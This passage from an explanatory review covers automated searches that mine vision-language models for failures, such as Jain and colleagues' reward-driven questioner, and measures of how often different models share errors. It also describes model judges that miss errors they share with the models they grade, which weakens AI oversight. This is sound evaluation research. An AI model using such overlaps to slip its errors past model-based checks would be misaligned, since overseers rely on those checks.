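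This kind of failure has persisted longer than failures on particular photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. Six years later, the DASH search by Augustin and colleagues found many photographs in which VLMs reported an absent object because it usually appears in such scenes.

### A new search for each model

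A fixed test can only show whether a new model still fails on an old model's mistakes. To find out where the new model is weak, researchers have to search it directly, as Jain and colleagues did with three VLMs: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. (The numbers before "B" are billions of parameters.)

The questioner wrote two questions for each of 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO, and a larger Qwen model checked the questions and the answers. A question was valid if it was grammatical, stood on its own, required looking at the picture and had one clear answer. The questioner's reward for a question was

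*R* = *a* (*d*₁ + *d*₂) *V* (1 − *C*) − *b* (1 − *V*)

*V* is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, *C* is 1 if the VLM answered correctly and 0 otherwise, and *a* and *b* set the sizes of the reward and the penalty. *d*₁ is high when the question differs in meaning from earlier questions about the same picture that the VLM got wrong. *d*₂ is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of earlier questions that opened with the same two words.

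The questioner therefore gets no points for a question that the VLM answers correctly, and loses points for an invalid one. Without the variety terms, the failure rate on the smallest VLM rose from 47.6% to 66.7%, but the questioner achieved this by repeating a few templates such as "How many". The failure rate depends on the design of the search as well as on the VLM.

Jain and colleagues also tried a larger questioner and a simpler search called expert iteration. In each of five rounds, the questioner wrote questions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those the VLM got wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training, judged the final questions and answers.

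| Questioner | Search | Failures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Failures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Failures, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 44.6% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Expert iteration | 38.4% | 28.7% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 54.3% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Expert iteration | 40.7% | 31.5% | 26.8% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that failures fall consistently as the VLM's capacity increases, but in the third row the 7B model failed slightly more often than the 3B one.

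The table also gives some idea of whether size or generation matters more. The first two VLMs belong to the same generation but differ in size, while the last two are close in size but a generation apart. With reinforcement learning, the larger of the first two did about as badly as the smaller, and nearly all the improvement came with the new generation. With expert iteration, about two thirds of the improvement came with size. Because the two searches gave different results, these data don't show which matters more.

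### Skills that stayed hard and skills that improved

To find out which skills the VLMs lacked, Jain and colleagues had a model list the skills that each valid question requires, then grouped similar skills. Each cell below gives the failure rates for the 3B, 7B and 8B models, in that order.

| Skill | With the 3B questioner | With the 7B questioner |
|---|---|---|
| Sign recognition | 57.5%, 49.2%, 49.9% | 60.2%, 49.6%, 60.6% |
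| Traffic sign recognition | 59.6%, 48.6%, 40.7% | 68.8%, 51.1%, 59.0% |
| Logo recognition | 56.6%, 48.6%, 49.3% | 59.0%, 59.5%, 55.1% |
| Label detection | 61.9%, 49.4%, 43.1% | 61.3%, 54.1%, 50.4% |
| Fine-grained difference detection | 58.2%, 44.4%, 12.2% | not among the published skills |
| Adjacency relations | 51.4%, 46.3%, 16.4% | 50.5%, 50.0%, 16.3% |
| User-interface recognition | 56.6%, 60.9%, 23.5% | 54.9%, 52.4%, 50.0% |

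The first four skills stayed hard for every model, and all four involve reading text or symbols that are often small in a photograph. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that more capacity alone won't remove these failures. The failures could also come from encoders receiving too little detail, since the comparison of CLIP with SigLIP2 encoders found that the encoder and its image size matter most for reading text.

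The newest model was much better at detecting fine-grained differences and at adjacency relations (which objects are next to each other). The evidence is stronger for adjacency relations, because the failure rate fell to about 16% with both questioners. A single questioner could have missed the questions that the new model gets wrong.

That seems to have happened with user-interface recognition, such as reading what is on a screen. Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 23.5% of the questions from the smaller questioner and seemed to have mostly overcome the problem, but it failed on 50.0% of those from the larger one, about as often as the older models. The two older models' failure rates fell with the larger questioner, so its questions were not simply harder for every model. It may have found a type of question that was still hard for the newest one. A low failure rate after one search therefore means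 that the model does well on the questions that this questioner can write.

Small samples may explain part of the change. Jain and colleagues left skills with 20 or fewer questions out of their count of skills, but don't report how many questions each rate is based on. With 25 questions, chance could move a rate of 50% by about 20 points either way, and with 100 questions by about 10 points.

The way questions were sorted into skills must also have changed between two of the report's analyses. One lists user-interface recognition among the skills that the simpler searches found and reinforcement learning missed. The other gives a failure rate of 56.6% for that skill with reinforcement learning and the same pair of models.

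The questions need three skills each on average. One question asks which traffic light is left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A model that recognises every sign in the picture can still get this wrong, and its error could count as a failure of sign recognition.

### What the comparison can show

The results show that failure categories recur across models, but not how often failures transfer, because each model answered its own set of questions. Jain and colleagues could calculate a transfer rate by testing Qwen3-VL-8B on the questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed and on a comparable set of unmined questions.

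FuzzingRL comes closer to that test. Xu and colleagues trained a question writer against Qwen2.5-VL-32B, then tried it on that model's successor of the same nominal size, Qwen3-VL-32B. The successor got 26.2% of the questions wrong, compared with 34.5% for the older model, so much of what the question writer had learned may still have worked. But the two models were tested on different photographs and graded mostly by different judges, and it is unknown how much the questions raised the error rate above a baseline.

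Jain and colleagues' results are also uncertain because their judge, Gemini, makes mistakes. Five people assessed each of 1,200 answers, and Gemini agreed with their verdict 75% of the time on whether the answer was wrong. Its mistakes may well be concentrated in a few skills, which would distort some comparisons more than others. Gemini rated only 16.4% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on adjacency relations as wrong, so it can't have rejected many correct answers there. It could reject many more on small signs and logos, where it may misread the picture itself. Those errors would recur with every VLM and make the skill look persistently hard.

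All three models also come from one developer and are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. That range is too narrow to show which failures persist in the largest systems.

### Similar skills in the largest models

Newer benchmarks suggest that some of these weaknesses shrink in larger models. *PointerBench* (2026) tests whether a model can point to the right place on a computer screen, a task related to user-interface recognition. GPT-5 averaged 23.0 points out of 100, GPT-5.4 46.2, GPT-5.5 59.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol 77.7. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.8 and Claude Opus 5 scored 81.1. Several Gemini models scored below 4, but the benchmark did not convert their coordinates to its own frame of reference, so those scores may reflect the answer format more than the models' visual ability.

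Material identification was among the skills that stayed hard for Jain and colleagues' small models, with failure rates of 55.7%, 41.4% and 39.5%. *AppCon-Bench* (2026) tests how well VLMs judge the appearance of materials. Models with 27 to 38 billion parameters tended to do better than smaller ones, and recent Qwen models did better than older models such as LLaVA. People still did significantly better than the models on all four tasks that required matching materials between pictures. On a fifth task, which had no reference picture, most of the larger models did at least as well as people.

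Google's models show the same trend on *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35%, 60% and 60% on three groups of tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66%, 82% and 84%.

The best current models still make errors on simple visual tasks. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on 24 such tasks, including counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes. GPT-6 Astra got 92.6% right on the standard version and 80.6% on a version unlike the benchmark's training examples. Gemini 4 Argon got 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 71.3% and 48.7%.

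These results show that newer models are better at many visual skills, but not whether they still fail the questions that an older model failed.

### Repair or familiarity with the test

A model can improve on a published test by learning the skill or by seeing the test during training. ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, so a training set of billions of web images may well contain some of them. This probably isn't the main reason for the higher scores, since the three Perception Encoder models also improved on ObjectNet (71.9%, 84.7% and 88.2%), which uses photographs of objects in unusual settings.

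The same doubt applies to question-based tests such as NaturalBench, which are easier to train on because they come with answers. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned one of the questioners they used for comparison on questions from six published tests and MMVP, the test of image pairs that CLIP confuses. A developer could just as easily train a VLM to answer those questions, and its MMVP score would then be weak evidence of how it handles other pairs that look alike to CLIP.

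New questions from the same search procedure can separate the two explanations. If a model improves on the published questions but not on new ones, it has probably just learned the published ones. If it improves on both by a similar amount, the repair is real, at least for questions of that kind. The fall in failures on adjacency relations is better evidence of a real repair than a higher score on a fixed test would be, because the questioner wrote new questions for each model.

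Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 80% of the photographs in ImageNet-A and tested it on the other 20%. Accuracy on the held-back photographs did not improve, so whatever the network learned from the 80% did not carry over. The makers of a mined set could hold back part of it in the same way to check whether later gains on the public part are genuine.

### New failures in successors

A successor can also fail on inputs that its predecessor got right. Average scores reveal this only when the successor does worse overall. If the old model got 80% of a set of questions right and the new one gets 70%, at least 10% of the questions went from right to wrong. If the average rises, the new model may still get some questions wrong that the old one got right.

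The benchmark *MMOOC* (2026) contains a clear case of larger and newer models doing worse. On one half of one task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 92%, Qwen3-VL-30B 86%, Qwen3.5-27B 84% and Qwen3.5-122B 70%. If the first and last models answered the same questions, Qwen3-VL-8B got right between 22% and 30% of the questions that made up this half and Qwen3.5-122B got those same questions wrong. Every score in this half is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 questions, so the drop from 92% to 70% would be at least 11 questions and is unlikely to be chance alone.

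The drop appears in only part of the benchmark. On the other half of the same task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 88.0% and Qwen3.5-122B scored 90.5%. Even there, Qwen3-VL-8B could have correctly answered up to 9.5% of the questions that Qwen3.5-122B got wrong, offset by a larger number that only Qwen3.5-122B answered correctly.

Versions of the same model can also differ in this way. *PointerBench* reports that GPT-5.6 Terra got 91.6% on the Sheets part and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro got 52.0%, so on at least 39.6% of the Sheets items, the Pro version failed and the ordinary version succeeded. The Pro version's errors may come from how it reports a position on the screen and not from how it sees the screen, but a user would still get the wrong spreadsheet cell.

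Jain and colleagues' results contain a weaker sign of the same thing. With the larger questioner, the failure rate on traffic signs rose from 51.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 59.0% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, and on signs in general from 49.6% to 60.6%. The two models faced different questions, though, so the newer one's may just have been harder. Mining only the newer model would not settle this either, because we would not know how the older model would have answered the same questions. Running both models on all the failures found by either search would show which errors the newer model has fixed, which it has kept and which are new.

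## Errors shared by models with no common parts

DenseNet-121 failed on nearly every photograph mined on ResNet-50, although the two networks have different designs and share no weights. DeepFloyd, which uses T5 rather than CLIP to encode text, also failed on most of the prompts that MultiMon mined using CLIP. Mined failures are a poor guide to how often models share errors, because the inputs were selected for causing failures. Several groups have instead given many models the same ordinary test questions and counted how often their errors coincide.

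### Error consistency

Two accurate models agree on most inputs simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will still be right together or wrong together on 82% of inputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure they called error consistency:

κ = (*o* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*)

Here *o* is the observed share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. *e* is the share expected if their errors were unrelated, which is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) for models with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂. κ is 0 when the errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and 1 when both models err on exactly the same inputs.

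Suppose that model A gets 200 of 1,000 photographs wrong, model B gets 300 wrong, and 150 of these are the same photographs. Both models are right on 650 and both are wrong on 150, so *o* is 80%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, so κ is 0.18 ÷ 0.38, or 0.47. The transfer rate from A to B is 150 ÷ 200 = 75%, and B's base failure rate is 30%, so the lift is 2.5.

κ and lift are two ways of expressing the same overlap. If the models' error rates are *q*₁ and *q*₂, κ equals 2*q*₁*q*₂(lift − 1) ÷ (1 − *e*), so it is zero exactly when the lift is 1. Its maximum falls when one model is much better than the other. Even if B had failed on every photograph that A failed on, κ would only be 0.74.

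Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of 16 image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet, on ordinary photographs and on altered pictures: outlines, silhouettes, and images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. On the altered pictures, the networks' errors matched one another more closely than people's errors did. Networks from the same design family made more similar errors on average, but the highest κ, 0.79, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which come from different families. The networks' errors matched people's much less closely. On the images that combine shape and texture, κ was 0.33 between people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50.

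These classifiers are long out of date. They were also all trained on the same photographs, so the study can't separate the effect of shared data from that of similar designs. Later work suggests that data matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2021 study found early signs that classifiers trained on more data make errors more like people's.

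### Language models

On a multiple-choice test, error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if the models chose different options. Goel and colleagues therefore developed CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which has the same form as κ but measures how likely the two models are to choose the same option. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add the products, then average over all questions. The chance level is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of options and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are now the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Two models that average 50% on ten-option questions would agree 27.8% of the time by chance.

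"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" used CAPA to compare the errors of 130 language models on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. It sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Errors were more similar in the more accurate groups. This held in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most of the Big-Bench Hard tasks.

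Growing confidence could explain part of this rise, since CAPA goes up when two models with the same preferences become more confident in them. But Goel and colleagues found much the same trend when they counted only each model's top answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on four-option questions from the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. For 349 open models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

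They then used a regression to estimate what makes two models' errors alike. On the HuggingFace data, a typical pair with different developers and different architectures gave the same wrong answer 40% of the time, 27 points above random. Sharing a developer added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added 7.6, both much less than the 27 points that unrelated models had in common. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often. The architecture effect may partly reflect shared weights, because the HuggingFace set includes many fine-tuned versions of other developers' models.

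Kim and colleagues don't report transfer rates, but their regressions allow a rough estimate for a typical pair of models from different developers. On HELM, such a pair disagreed on 31.1% of all questions and on 76.0% of the questions that at least one model got wrong. Because two models can disagree only if at least one is wrong, at least one was wrong on 31.1 ÷ 76.0 = 40.9% of all questions. They gave the same wrong answer on 40.9 − 31.1 = 9.8% of all questions. That was 60.2% of the questions both got wrong, so both were wrong on about 9.8 ÷ 0.602 = 16.3% of all questions. The same steps work for HuggingFace, where the typical pair also has different architectures.

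| Typical pair from different developers | HELM | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model wrong | 40.9% | 67.8% |
| Both wrong | 16.3% | 40.5% |
| Average error rate | 28.6% | 54.2% |
| Transfer rate | 57% | 75% |
| Lift | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.40 | 0.45 |

These figures are approximate because they combine averages over many pairs and treat the two models in each pair as equally accurate. The lift is lower on HuggingFace mainly because models that fail on 54% of questions can't have a lift above about 1.8. The overlap measured by κ is similar on both leaderboards.

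### Vision-language models and image generators

The closest equivalent for VLMs is *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026), which tested three small commercial models, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku, on 17,056 questions about photographs. Each model answered each question three times, and a question counted as a failure only if all three answers were wrong. For each pair of models, both failed on 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one failed on. If the two models fail equally often, 48% to 54% of one model's failures transfer to the other. Independent failures would overlap this much only if each model failed on about half of all the questions, which is unlikely here, so the lift is probably well above 1.

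GPT-5 then sorted the errors into 12 categories, such as counting and spatial relations. When two models failed the same question, GPT-5 gave their errors the same label 71% to 76% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems because some labels would match by chance. If 60% of errors fell into one category, unrelated labels would match at least 36% of the time. GPT-5 also saw the same photograph and question when it labeled each model's error, which could have made the labels more likely to match.

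The researchers could also predict these failures without seeing the three models' answers. They trained a small classifier on the internal state of a fourth VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B. Given one question that a model failed and one that it didn't, the classifier rated the failed one as riskier about 80% of the time. They also trained a model to write a short hint for each question. Its hints improved the accuracy of five VLMs that weren't used to train it, so a repair can transfer between developers too.

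Other studies of VLMs are harder to interpret:

- *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that errors on MMMU, a test with college-level questions, correlated strongly between open VLMs with the same architecture and weakly between those with different ones. It used different models and a different test from the hinting study, and either could explain the contrast.
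- *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models on clean and corrupted inputs. The average overlap between two models' failures rose from 0.17 on clean inputs to 0.49 under the strongest corruption. But overlap measured this way rises automatically with error rates. Two unrelated models that each fail on 30% of inputs would have an overlap of 0.18, and two that fail on 65% would have one of 0.48.
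- *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* shows individual questions on which three separately trained VLMs with different vision encoders gave the same confident wrong answer while ignoring the image. A common habit of guessing from the text might explain these cases, but a shared encoder can't.

There seems to be no comparable survey of image generators. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) found that garbled text and distorted geometry were the two most common errors that every generator introduced on its own. The same kinds of error therefore recur across generators, but this doesn't show that the generators fail on the same prompts. *FineGRAIN* (2025) has human labels for five generators on the same prompts, which would be enough to calculate κ. However, all five contain a CLIP encoder, so every pair shares a component.

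### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Errors can overlap more than we'd expect by chance just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, half the questions are hard, and the models' errors are otherwise unrelated. Each model's error rate is 30%, so they would both be wrong on 9% of questions by chance, but they are both wrong on 13%, which gives a lift of 1.4 and a κ of 0.19.

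Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty could explain why better models' errors are more alike. Similarity was about the same for easy and hard questions and rose only slightly for the hardest, so difficulty probably isn't the main reason. But they defined a hard question as one that few models answered correctly, so a question that is easy for people would also count as hard if all the models had the same gap in their training.

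The comparison with random guessing has a similar weakness, because some wrong options on a test are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a better baseline that accounts for how often other models that get a question wrong choose the same answer.

Faulty answer keys also create shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 language models it tested got wrong. The key was correct for most of them. But on seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and for six of these the key was wrong or more than one option was right.

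### Where shared errors could come from

Near-perfect agreement on wrong answers is the clearest sign of reused components. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Llama model that reads images and a text-only Llama model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of their shared errors, as we'd expect if one was built on the other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of theirs. Both were wrong on about 22% of the 14,042 questions, and their wrong answers differed on only about four. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links these two models, so models with different names may have a common origin that outsiders can't see. The surveys can only suggest that reused components cause shared errors, whereas the experiments that swapped a VLM's vision encoder tested this directly.

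Overlapping training data is a plausible cause, but the evidence is less direct because none of the following comparisons changed only the training data. Goel and colleagues compared two Falcon3 models from the same developer, one a transformer and the other built on Mamba, a different architecture. Before instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests), the two had a CAPA of 0.06, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 between the Mamba model and similar models from Meta and Mistral. Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. After instruction tuning, however, the Falcon transformer was more similar to the Meta and Mistral transformers (0.16 to 0.17) than to the Falcon Mamba model (0.11), so architecture may matter as well. They also found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, perhaps because developers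 tune them on similar data.

Models can also learn the same shortcut because they train on the same task. CLIP learns by matching each image in a batch to its own caption. For image *i*, training minimises

−log [exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ)]

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates right from wrong captions. Suppose that the right caption is "a girl pushing a boy" and the others describe a plate of pasta, two buses and a beach. The words "girl" and "boy" are enough to pick it out. Word order would help only if the batch also contained "a boy pushing a girl", which is rare when batches are random. The same goes for "few" and "many" or "with" and "without", since the other words in the caption usually settle the match.

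Every model trained this way has the same weak incentive to learn word order, even if its weights and data differ from CLIP's. This could explain why other CLIP-type models share many of CLIP's failures, but it doesn't apply to T5 or other models trained on text alone. It may also not fully explain CLIP's own failures. Li and colleagues gave CLIP extra training with swapped captions, which should have removed the shortcut for left and right, but it still got about half of the photographs wrong.

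The last possible explanation is training on other models' outputs. In an experiment designed for another purpose, Goel and colleagues trained small models on correct labels for 15 tasks with two possible answers, then trained larger models on the small models' answers. For comparison, they also trained the larger models on correct labels.

The small model got some questions wrong that the larger model got right after training on correct labels. When trained on the small model's answers instead, the larger model got 28% of these questions wrong, compared with about 3% of the questions that both models had got right. Some of this gap exists because the small model's errors are concentrated on harder questions, and because retraining on a different random half of the data changes about 10% of answers anyway. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that models can inherit errors this way.

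### Judges that make the same errors

Shared errors also affect mining tools, because many use a language model to decide whether an answer is wrong. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose errors were more like its own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues likewise found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

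A mining tool that uses a model as its judge will miss failures that the judge shares with the source model. These failures occur in at least two models, so they are probably more likely than average to transfer. A set of mined failures may therefore contain too few of the most widely shared ones, which would make transfer rates look too low. Tests with a reliable answer key or human markers avoid this problem.

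### Algorithmic monoculture

If many organisations rely on the same algorithm, one flaw can affect all of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call this algorithmic monoculture, and show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can lower the average quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives. Two employers who use the same ranking of applicants miss the same good candidate, whereas if their rankings differ, one can hire someone the other missed. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the concern to shared components. According to Kim and colleagues, the paper's hypothesis is that models with the same components are more likely to have correlated outputs.

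Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using different models only partly solves the problem. They simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable. In a version where each employer could hire only one person, applicants got jobs they liked better on average when every employer used the same model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out of every opportunity.

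Shared components also make repairs harder. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can fix a flaw for every user at once. But image generators and VLMs contain their own copies of CLIP, so the developer of each system would have to install a repaired encoder, check that nothing else got worse and, as Tong and colleagues warned, perhaps retrain the system.
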